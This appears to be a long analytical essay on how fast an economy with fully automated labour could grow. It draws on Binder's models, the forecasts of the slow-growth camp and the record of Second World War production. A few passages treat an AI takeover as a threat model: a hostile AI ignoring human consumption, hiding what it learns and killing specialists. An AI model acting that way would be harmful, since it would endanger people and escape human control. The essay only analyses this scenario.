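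Declining ore quality would slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of industry. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Binder estimates that copper mines would need twice as much equipment per ton by the time the economy was five times as large, but more expensive metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy five times the present size would use some 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion are left. The economy would have to switch to other energy sources after doubling about once, and Binder finds that it would grow at about 0.5 a year or a little less with nuclear power or with solar panels and batteries.

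The choice of country doesn't change the result much. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser data and found an average growth rate of 0.54 a year, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable. Germany's economy would grow the slowest, at 0.39 a year, and would double in 1.8 years.

All of these figures assume that the robots use the production methods of 2017. In the third part, Binder lets them choose methods that suit cheap labour. For example, they can do without offices and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, which makes sense when the economy doubles every year. They can also return to older methods. The American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery. A steel mill of 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but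 less equipment for each ton of steel, and equipment limits the growth of a robot economy. After these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This is the least secure part of his work, as he largely acknowledges. Some of the gains depend on extrapolating from small changes in wages to a collapse in the price of labour, and nobody has tried to run a modern supply chain on a mixture of methods from five decades.

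No country has come close to even the slower rates. Growth of 0.59 a year means 80% more output every year. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum essay, gives South Korea as an example of fast growth. South Korea's physical capital grew at about 13% a year, a rate at which capital doubles in five and a half years. The essay also says that multiplying the capital stock by ten in ten years would be far too expensive with today's technology, even though this needs growth of only 0.23 a year, well below Binder's figure. This conflicts with Binder's estimate less than it seems to, because he assumes that new factories need no human workers.

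### Factories that take two years to build

An economy can double every year even if a factory takes two years to build, because builders can start new factories before earlier ones open. In a steadily growing economy, the factories that open this year are those that builders started two years ago, when the economy was smaller, and builders are already working on a larger number. Delay still slows growth because it ties up materials that could have been producing something.

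Binder calculates the effect separately for structures and equipment, at wartime running and with robot costs included. With no delay on equipment, he gets these results:

| Delay on structures | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.95 years |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years |

A two-year delay lengthens the doubling time by about half a year. Adding a six-month delay on equipment lowers the growth rate only slightly further, to 0.46 per year.

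Each of these delays also corresponds to a construction time about twice as long, because a builder uses materials gradually and the last ones wait only days before the factory opens. A factory that takes two years to build therefore belongs in the one-year row, with a doubling time of 1.2 years. Binder assumes a delay of six months, which corresponds to a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days.

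The model optimistically assumes that planners deliver each machine just as its building is ready. If all capital were delayed by two years, the lead-time equation would give growth of 0.37 a year from the same starting point of 0.79. The economy would then double in 1.9 years, which is more than twice as long as with no delay but still fast by any historical standard.

In the third part, Binder excludes the waiting lists of several years for turbines and transformers from the calculation, because they reflect how many orders are ahead of a customer rather than how long a turbine takes to make. This is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough turbine factories. But in the first years it would not have them, and a builder who needed a turbine would have to wait or outbid someone else.

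### Getting from today's economy to a fast-growing one

The growth rates above apply to an economy already reorganised around machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy produces mostly services and consumer goods. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the reorganisation would take.

Binder first uses a simple model. Investors put a share $s$ of GDP, $Y$, into a fully automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital $K$ then grows by

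$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + sY \quad\text{so that}\quad K = \frac{sY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

If it takes $k$ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated sector produces as much as the whole existing economy when $K = kY$. Solving for the time gives

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1 + gk/s\right)}{g}$$

With growth of 0.59 a year and, for illustration, $k = 3$, total output first doubles after 5.0 years if investors put in 10% of GDP, and after 3.3 years if they put in 30%. Investing 30% is probably unachievable. American private investment is about 18% of GDP, and only 13% goes into physical assets, so Binder takes 13% as a rough upper bound, at which he estimates a first doubling in about five years. The size of the investment matters surprisingly little because it appears inside a logarithm. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, the formula gives 12.7 years, close to Binder's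 figure of about twelve.

At this first doubling, AI-run industry matches human industry, which is the threshold for a fast scenario. On Binder's numbers, this happens about five years after full automation, much later than a one-year doubling time might suggest. Those five years take up most of the "few years" that a fast scenario allows.

His more detailed model follows 71 industries. A planner decides every moment where to invest, and nobody's consumption may fall below its present level. Machinery and metals double in months because the United States makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment, and Binder uses their output as his measure of the economy's size. At wartime running, they double after the following number of years:

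| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Delays matter much more here than in steady growth, because the economy begins with no automated factories under construction and gains almost nothing during the first delay. At a reinvestment rate of 50%, a one-year delay makes the first doubling take more than twice as long. The next doubling is quicker. With the same reinvestment rate and a half-year delay, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later.

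In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. If it then doubles about once a year, factories must be making roughly 14 million robots a year, slightly more than the million a month that AI 2027 reaches about a year after superintelligence. Some difference in timing is to be expected, because Binder's model covers only the United States and gives the planner no superhuman engineering skill. But the difference suggests that AI 2027's million a month depends on superintelligence finding much better ways to build things, and that automation with present methods would take several years longer.

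The model also suggests that refitting old factories would not make the whole economy grow much faster. Binder lets the planner dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse the parts, but this speeds up the growth of utilities by a few months at most, even when almost nothing is wasted. Most existing capital is either already making things people need or is housing, which is no use for building factories.

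People would notice the boom before it made them richer. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder predicts that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before, as in AI 2027's special economic zones.

### Scarce inputs, consumption, regulation and the missing workers

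Both models use averages, which can obscure a single part that nobody can make quickly. Binder's transition model has only 71 industries, so a rare machine or material is grouped into a much larger category. Chips are the most commonly cited example of such a bottleneck, and dysprosium, a metal used in heat-resistant magnets, is another. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, and Binder thinks a much larger economy might have to mine material weighing 50 to 100 times as much as the dysprosium it needed. Since mining is a small part of the total, this extra mining hardly affects his growth rate.

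Using coarser industry categories can lower the estimated growth rate. When Binder goes from 398 industries to 71, the free-labour rate falls from 0.61 to 0.57 a year, because broad averages mix slow industries with the fast ones that a growing economy would choose. Scarce parts are less of a problem in steady growth, because planners can build extra capacity for them in advance. That capacity doesn't exist yet in the first few years, so Denain and Rivière's method of counting parts one by one is a better guide to that period, although it misses the new suppliers that a boom would create.

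Consumption slows growth in a more predictable way. In the last row of Binder's table of costs, a little over half of the surplus is reinvested, and the later essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as productive after two years. A hostile AI system that had taken control would have no reason to produce for people, so the row without consumption applies to it. Before taking control, it would have to work within an economy that still fed and housed everyone.

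Binder argues that governments could slow the build-out but would find it very hard to stop. If a state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and a country that gave them up would fall behind one that did not. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, covers the same argument that competition makes restraint unstable. This competition makes a permanent ban unlikely, but a delay of several years needs far less agreement. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when predicting the date of the explosion, but in a scenario timed from the arrival of superintelligence, a few years is most of the difference between the fast and slow views.

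The largest assumption is full automation. Binder points out that economists who predict a few extra percentage points of growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, because once machines do all the work, neither construction delays nor scarce resources can bring growth down that far. He adds that they may be right, but that their prediction is then "a claim about technology rather than economics." His own conclusion also depends on a claim about technology. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder's analyses showed an industrial explosion to be possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

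Binder's essay gives reasons to expect full automation. An AI system that could do every remote job would have to be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, and he thinks those skills would carry over to running a robot. It also wouldn't need very good hands. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. These examples show that a skilled operator can do skilled work with crude hardware, but not that the hardware can work cheaply, quickly and reliably enough for a factory.

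Binder doesn't think a few tasks that AI systems couldn't yet do would make much difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, this would take about five years, and he expects AI systems to learn the remaining tasks by then. But the argument depends on workers being interchangeable. Most people could start lifting boxes right away, but very few could repair the machines in a chip plant, and training the rest would take years.

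## The case that industrial growth would take a decade or more

Writers who expect slow industrial growth mostly doubt Binder's premise that machines will soon do all the work, and seldom dispute how fast industry could grow if machines did. Some think capable robots will arrive late. Others point to the years it takes for working machines to be widely adopted, to unwritten industrial know-how, or to laws and public resistance that slow construction. Their timelines usually start from the present day instead of from the arrival of superintelligence.

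### What the slow forecasts claim

In a conversation for Asterisk magazine, Cotra gave a median forecast of ten years until AI could do without humans, and Lee gave 50. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. He based these numbers on a strong intuition from years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots, and did not calculate how fast factories could be built. Industrial growth accounts for only ten to twenty of his 50 years, the time he allows between a working humanoid prototype and mass use.

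The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades", much as electricity did. They count from the present rather than from the arrival of superintelligence, which they consider an incoherent idea. They divide the route from invention to impact into four stages: new methods, new products, early adoption and adaptation. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, each stage has its own speed limit. For example, unreliability slows products, while laws and norms slow adaptation. Better AI methods therefore speed up only part of the process. If each stage took ten years, instant progress in methods would cut the total from 40 years to 30. The AI 2027 team would reply that a superintelligent system could also design the products and lobby for the laws.

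Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate build rates either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that the AI 2027 team keeps asking them what 2035 or 2045 will look like, and that such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. But they accept that they would be wrong if anyone developed and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade. In a joint statement with three of the AI 2027 forecasters, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that the results would not be normal. The statement defines strong AGI as AI systems that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well as the best of them and faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore predicting that nothing like superintelligence will arrive soon, not that growth would be slow after it did.

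Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) comes closer to forecasting slow industrial growth. It reviews an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who imagined self-replicating robot factories covering the Nevada desert. The reviewer agrees that AI will soon outsmart humans but thinks a robot workforce will take "decades at best", because nobody can increase production of one advanced product without increasing production of all its components. Production does depend on suppliers in this way, but Binder's model already includes them, and its first doubling takes only about four to seven years with realistic delays. Something else would also have to slow growth for it to take decades. The reviewer also lists failed predictions, such as Herbert Simon's guess in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Those predictions were about when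 AI would arrive, so their failure is a reason to expect industrial growth to start late rather than to be slow once it starts.

Economists who expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to yearly growth can cite the steam engine as a precedent. James Watt patented his in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, according to IMF (2025). Steam-powered industries were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and workers had to move into factories. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good example of a similar delay, but he thinks other episodes deserve equal weight, including the productivity boom after the Second World War, which owed little to radical new technology.

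A small start matters less if the new sector grows very fast. Suppose automated industry makes up 1% of the economy and grows 80% a year, which is Binder's rate with delays included, while everything else grows 2%. The whole economy would grow 2.8% in the first year, 3.4% in the second and 4.4% in the third. The automated sector would match the rest of the economy in size after about eight years. One or two points of extra growth could therefore come from an ordinary technology or from the start of an industrial explosion.

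| Forecast | Time claimed | Counted from | Build-rate calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, self-sufficient AI | 50 years (median) | the present | none |
| Lee, 100 million to a billion robots | 10–20 years | first working prototype | none |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, transformative effects | decades | 2025 | none |
| Nautilus, robot workforce | decades | 2024 | none |
| Binder, first doubling of output | about 5 years | full automation | input-output model |

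### Robots that can replace people

Lee's main doubt is about robot bodies. He argues that robots can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but that picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which human hands judge with a great many touch sensors. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects but nobody can build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

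Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as self-driving cars were. If so, better software could make existing robots far more useful. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined superintelligences in a data centre steering today's best robots as they weld and screw parts together. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though someone might have to redesign the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

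He still expects people to keep a share of the work, because it is usually cheaper to have a specialised robot do 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, and the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and someone has to crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables. This is a good argument against early self-sufficiency but a weaker one against fast growth. As Binder argued about leftover tasks, industry could grow many times over before it ran short of people to do them, so AI-run industry could outgrow human industry long before it could survive without people.

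### General Motors' factory of the future

In the 1980s, General Motors (GM), the first company to install a robotic arm, tried to build a factory that could run without people. Its chairman, Roger Smith, wanted machines to work with the lights out at a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, and help GM keep up with its Japanese rivals. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) describes the result as shambolic. The robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly. Costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually closed the factory.

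In 1985 Smith had been especially impressed by a robot that picked up an egg. But a demonstration has to work only once, while an assembly line has to work all day. Suppose each car needs 500 robot operations, and any mistake leaves a fault:

| Success rate per operation | Cars without a fault |
|---|---|
| 99% | fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 61 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 95 in 100 |

A robot that can see it has fitted a bumper crooked can take it off and try again. If it caught and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate would rise from 99.9% to 99.99% with no improvement in dexterity. Saginaw's robots could not correct their mistakes this way, so their failure to recognise cars is weak evidence about how machines that can perceive and plan would perform.

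Modern factories have already solved some of GM's problems. Cameras and sensors now guide robotic arms, and Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, took robots that had fitted iPhone buttons and reprogrammed them to install microchips. A Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, makes 1,500 variants of machine controllers and produces about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. But even in this showcase factory, which still needs people, output per worker has doubled on average only every eight or nine years.

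GM's cost overruns are harder to dismiss. Even when each machine works well separately, engineers find some faults only when the whole line is running. Simulation could expose many of these faults earlier, but until recently simulations of robots tended to fail when the lighting or the shape of an object changed. The Economist says only that large AI models may help. GM's experience at Saginaw suggests that the first fully automated factories will need a period of expensive repair, but it doesn't show how long a superintelligent engineer would need to complete it.

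### From a working prototype to millions of machines

Even robots that work can take years to spread. Six years before the Asterisk debate, Lee visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need maintenance and the profit on each delivery is small.

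His other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Its technology now works, but Lee expects Waymo to take years to replace most taxis because it must build vehicles and get regulators' approval. The technology also took longer to develop than people expected. About ten years earlier, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and observers thought they could predict when it would reach 99.99%. But the time needed to cut errors a hundredfold proved very hard to predict.

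Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety requirements also slowed the learning, because developers had to show that cars were safe in easy conditions before collecting data in harder ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data present AI needs, and future AI may need far less. The reply doesn't address the time needed to prove that a machine is reliable. A company that wants to be 95% sure that its robots fail less than once in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a thousand robots can provide in 30 hours. But engineers may have to run an elbow joint for two years to find out whether it lasts that long. Testing with heavier loads can be faster but may miss unexpected kinds of wear.

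The two camps also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI today. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used AI for help with diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys may have asked different doctors different questions. Either way, adopting a chatbot doesn't require factories or spare parts, and the AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry than in offices.

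Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good humanoids went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 in successive years. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started. The table below shows how many years it would take for the total number of robots made to reach 100 million and then a billion, assuming none wear out. The middle row starts from Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025, and the last row starts from the 100,000 robots a month that AI 2027 forecasts from converted car factories.

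| Output in first year | Yearly output doubles | Yearly output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17–20 years | 9–11 years |
| 16,000 | 13–16 years | 7–9 years |
| 1.2 million | 6–10 years | 4–6 years |

Lee's range of ten to twenty years fits the first two rows with yearly doubling, so it doesn't require factories to grow unusually slowly. High output in the first year saves as much time as a much faster growth rate. Whether mass production takes five years or fifteen therefore depends heavily on how many existing factories could switch to making robots.

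Lee's reservation was about repairs. If robots lasted a week instead of a year, the same rate of production would sustain only 1/52 as many working robots, and production would need almost six more doublings to compensate. This would add about six years to the times in the yearly-doubling column, unless mechanics could fix the robots cheaply.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Nautilus makes a similar point about AI in general, arguing that a computer can't learn from data that don't exist and that much knowledge exists only in people's heads.

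Cotra replied that companies will want to automate these jobs because chip production is holding AI back, so they will train AI systems on the specialists' work. Cotra also argued that a generally capable AI system could start badly, read the textbooks and learn by trial and error. Lee questioned the first argument because he suspected that chip plants had already automated most routine tasks, leaving people to deal with the unusual faults. Replacing those people would save wages but might not increase the plant's output much.

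His thought experiment fits a sudden extinction better than an industrial build-up. In AI 2027, the specialists are still working during 2028, and they could answer questions, wear cameras and correct the AI's mistakes. Once one AI system had learned a machine's quirks, that knowledge could be copied to every other instance, whereas a human expert has to train each newcomer. The know-how problem would therefore be worst at the first plant of each kind. It would also be worse for a hostile AI system that had to hide what it was learning, or for one that killed the specialists too soon.

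Learning by trial and error takes at least as long as the trials. If finding the right settings took 100 attempts in sequence and each attempt took a week, even an AI that learned all it could from each attempt would need almost two years. Running attempts in parallel would help only if the plant had spare machines and later attempts didn't depend on earlier results.

### Law, permits and public resistance

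Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is entering a heavily regulated world. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Nautilus cites the physics laboratory CERN, which spent $20 million and several years on a plan for its next collider before building anything. Better engineering would have shortened some of that work, but getting people to agree on a large project also takes time.

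The lead-time equation gives an idea of how much such waits could slow an automated economy. Without delays, but with the cost of robots included, Binder's economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. If permits held up every new plant and machine by five years, the rate would fall to 0.24 and the economy would double every 2.9 years. With a ten-year wait, it would double every 4.3 years. The delay would matter far more at the start, because no new plant would open for the first five or ten years. Slow permits alone could therefore produce a slow scenario, if governments applied them to the first plants and builders couldn't avoid them by converting old plants.

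Forecasters who expect a fast scale-up think governments will waive the rules, as in AI 2027's special economic zones. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that the first zones might cover only a few blocks of Detroit, where the car factories and workers already are. He thinks competition with China would leave governments little choice. If full automation meant growth of 50% a year and a half-hearted version meant 25%, he argues, a delay of more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". He also thinks a superintelligent system would probably be good at politics and could argue for the zones itself.

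The competition argument works only if leaders believe the growth forecasts early enough. A government that expected AI to add one percentage point to growth would see no reason to suspend its planning laws, and the first year of an industrial explosion might not change its mind. The argument is stronger once one country has visibly pulled ahead.

Cotra's argument relies less on governments. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities. Her reasons are that people in the industry like new technology, that it sells few closely regulated products, and that AI companies could buy or replace slow suppliers. This seems right for chip design and software, but is less convincing for mines and power stations, which local people can see and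 oppose.

### How much of the gap comes from different starting points

The joint statement in Asterisk gives dates for both camps. In late 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, while two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, gave 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, until 2075 or later. The two camps are at least 40 years apart, not counting the time needed to build factories. These five people have strong commitments and are not a sample of expert opinion, but their scenarios are the ones in dispute.

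More than half the disagreement between Cotra and Lee appears to be about when capable robots will arrive, and the rest about how fast they will spread. Lee's median of 50 years includes 10 to 20 for robots to spread, so he seems to expect the first fully capable robot in 30 to 40 years. Cotra's 10 years include perhaps two for adoption, which puts the necessary abilities about eight years away. Arrival therefore accounts for 22 to 32 years of the 40-year gap, and spread for 8 to 18. This split is rough, because medians don't add up exactly.

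The expected delay is longer when measured from the arrival of capable AI instead of capable robots. Lee had written before the debate that AI might have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but would not have enough bodies. He expects a delay of about 40 years from that point, most of it spent waiting for a good enough robot. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to design that robot almost at once. Lee concedes that enough smart AI systems would probably find a solution, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology and take decades.

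Forecasts of the starting date also change a lot. Between April and November 2025, the three AI 2027 forecasters moved their medians for strong AGI two to four years later. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for a related milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Each change is longer than the one year it takes to build the robot industry in AI 2027. Cotra also warns in Planned Obsolescence that a different definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a short forecast.

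### The estimates that almost nobody has made

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that forecasters have studied how good AI might become but not how hard particular technologies are to develop. Almost nobody, it says, tries to estimate things like how long capable AI systems would need to develop a robot as useful as a human worker. Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimate the time or resources those systems would need.

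Epoch AI says that most existing forecasts are about economic growth, which is a poor guide to when a given machine will exist. Engineers have designed distant technologies in detail, but usually without asking how much AI would speed up the work. Epoch AI knows of one public exception, a study in which Binder designs a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that it could double in weeks.

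Epoch AI responds to the objection that the future is too uncertain by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation correctly showed that spaceflight was possible but gave no date for it, which is a reason for caution when estimating the timing of a takeover.

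A harder objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests first asking what a billion AI systems that only match top human experts could do. If they could develop a technology within a few years, smarter systems could too. This method is less useful for arguing that growth would be slow, because smarter systems might still manage a task that a billion human-level experts could not.

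In the Asterisk debate, Cotra asked whether engineers could build a great robot hand for $100 million, and whether they lacked the knowledge or just a profitable reason to try. Neither she nor Lee knew. If money is the obstacle, a government in an arms race could quickly provide it. But if engineers lack the knowledge, the delay depends on how many designs they must build and wear out before one works.

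## Wartime conversion and the claim that AI could do it five times faster

During the Second World War, American factories multiplied their output of planes and tanks within a few years, using human managers and the machines of the 1940s. AI 2027 uses this as the baseline for its fivefold speed-up. Whether that speed-up is possible depends on how fast wartime output grew and what took up the time.

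### How much a war speeds up production

Denain and Rivière collected six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. For each case, they give the yearly multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after the shock. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time of output after |
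|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells (Ukraine war) | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small video-guided drones, worldwide (Ukraine war) | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range runs from Soviet tanks to American fighters and excludes two of the six products, synthetic rubber and drones. Synthetic rubber has a far higher multiplier because the industry started from almost nothing, and the United States still needed four years and a great deal of government money to build it. Drones have a lower multiplier worldwide, but production seems to have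 grown much faster in Ukraine, where it began in artisans' workshops and passed 2 million a year.

Dividing one multiplier by another understates how much growth sped up. The continuous growth rate of fighter production rose 4.6-fold, from $\ln 1.25 = 0.22$ a year to $\ln 2.8 = 1.03$. Tank production was already growing quickly, and its rate rose only 1.6-fold. AI 2027 applies its factor of five to the wartime rates, so fighter production would grow about 23 times as fast as before the war.

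People also ran all of these programmes, so the cases show only what money and urgency can do. Denain and Rivière point out that robots able to replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors might push harder than wartime governments did. But those governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

### The build-up before Pearl Harbor

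The American aircraft industry built fewer than 4,000 planes in 1938, mostly by hand. Its expansion began with British and French orders, more than three years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and brought the United States into the war. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history of the American air force, estimates that the money from these orders brought forward the peak of production by as much as a year. It gives the floor space of the plants that made airframes (planes without their engines), engines and propellers:

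| Date | Floor space (million square feet) |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | 9.5 |
| January 1940 | 13.1 |
| January 1941 | 25.5 |
| January 1943 | 117.1 |
| December 1943 | 175.0 |
| December 1944 | 167.4 |

Floor space had grown 2.7-fold by January 1941, almost a year before Pearl Harbor. Over the next two years it doubled about every 11 months, the fastest growth in the table.

The weight of military airframes produced rose more than 41-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling about every nine months, while the average floor space of airframe plants rose only about eightfold, so output per square foot rose roughly fivefold. Most plants ran little more than one shift a day at the start, and mass production then replaced handwork. Modern industry has less spare capacity, since by Binder's figures running around the clock would only about double output.

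In June 1940, with France falling, the Army's Chief of Staff estimated that the Army might need 36,000 planes a year by April 1942, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The whole industry could then build at most 15,000 a year. Congress had just lowered the limit on profits from aircraft contracts, and manufacturers refused to sign them. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with expensive plants and no orders. Seven weeks after Congress voted the money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. The deadlock lasted until October, when Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off new plants over five years.

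When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-plane plants authorised after June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none would reach full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war relied on extensions to older plants. Much of the growth in 1942 and 1943 therefore resulted from decisions made in 1940 and 1941, and measuring mobilisation from Pearl Harbor makes it look much faster than it was.

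The robot build-up in AI 2027 has no such head start, so it is better to count the wartime build-up from May 1940, when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. The floor-space figures peak 43 months later. A fifth of that is a little under nine months, so a one-year build-up is compatible with the guess that AI could do it five times faster, even when counting from this earlier date.

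### What the car industry converted and what it built new

AI 2027's description of car factories switching to planes is only partly right. In October 1940 the Army's air planners thought car plants lacked the floor space and clearance to assemble aircraft without extensive alterations. Car companies mostly made aircraft engines and parts, often in new buildings. Ford, Buick and Studebaker built new engine plants, while Packard refitted an unused one. Outside the established aircraft industry, only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled planes on a large scale.

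Conversion was slow to start partly because no car company wanted to give up its production lines while its rivals went on selling cars. The government paid for new plants instead. Conversion began in earnest only after the government stopped passenger car production at the end of January 1942. By June, about 66% of the industry's machine tools (the machines that cut and shape metal) were being used for war work. The car companies had earlier claimed that only 10 to 15% of their tools could be converted, while labour leaders and toolmakers had said 50%.

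Those five months are the best historical evidence for very fast conversion, and a good reason to distrust firms that say their equipment can't make anything else. But the industry already had about $4 billion of military work by the time of Pearl Harbor, and many of its new plants and extensions were well under way. And a factory whose machine tools are doing war work may still be months from full output.

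The official history gives the average time the air force's own projects took to go from the start of work to full production. The last column shows how long they would take at five times the speed.

| Project | Average time | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months | 6.2 months |
| Switching a plant to another type of plane | 28 months | 5.6 months |
| New engine plant | 23 months | 4.6 months |
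| Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 months | about 4.6 months |
| Expanding a working plant | 21 months | 4.2 months |

Switching a plant to another type of plane took almost as long as building a new plant, although the old type usually stayed in production for much of that time. Converting a car-engine factory saved almost no time over building a new one, because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new factory took to build. Across all kinds of plant, conversion was usually quicker than building new, but an existing building helps little when the product needs machines that don't yet exist, as may be true of humanoid robots.

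### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is probably the most famous example of the car industry's war effort, but it was a new factory rather than a converted one. Ford built it with government money on farmland that Henry Ford owned, and contributed its managers and its experience with moving assembly lines. The plant made the B-24, a four-engined bomber that another company, Consolidated, had designed.

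| Date | Event | Months since groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| September to November 1941 | Production of parts begins | 5–7 |
| September 1942 | First bomber leaves the line | 17 |
| December 1942 | Total for the year reaches 56 | 20 |
| April 1943 | 146 bombers in a month | 24 |
| April 1944 | 453 bombers in a month, about one per working hour | 36 |

The sources differ on some of these dates. Sherman, in the local newspaper *Belleville Area Independent*, says Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, but The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* says construction started in March. Treml (1987), in *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run*, dates the first bomber to 10 September 1942. The monthly figures come from the museum. The official history gives a peak of 428 bombers in August 1944, so the two sets of figures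 evidently measure different things.

The building went up quickly. Steel arrived two weeks after groundbreaking, and workers poured the concrete floor about eight weeks after that. They sealed off finished sections with plywood so that production could start while they built the rest. Ford was making parts within seven months, less than a fifth of the time it took to reach one bomber an hour.

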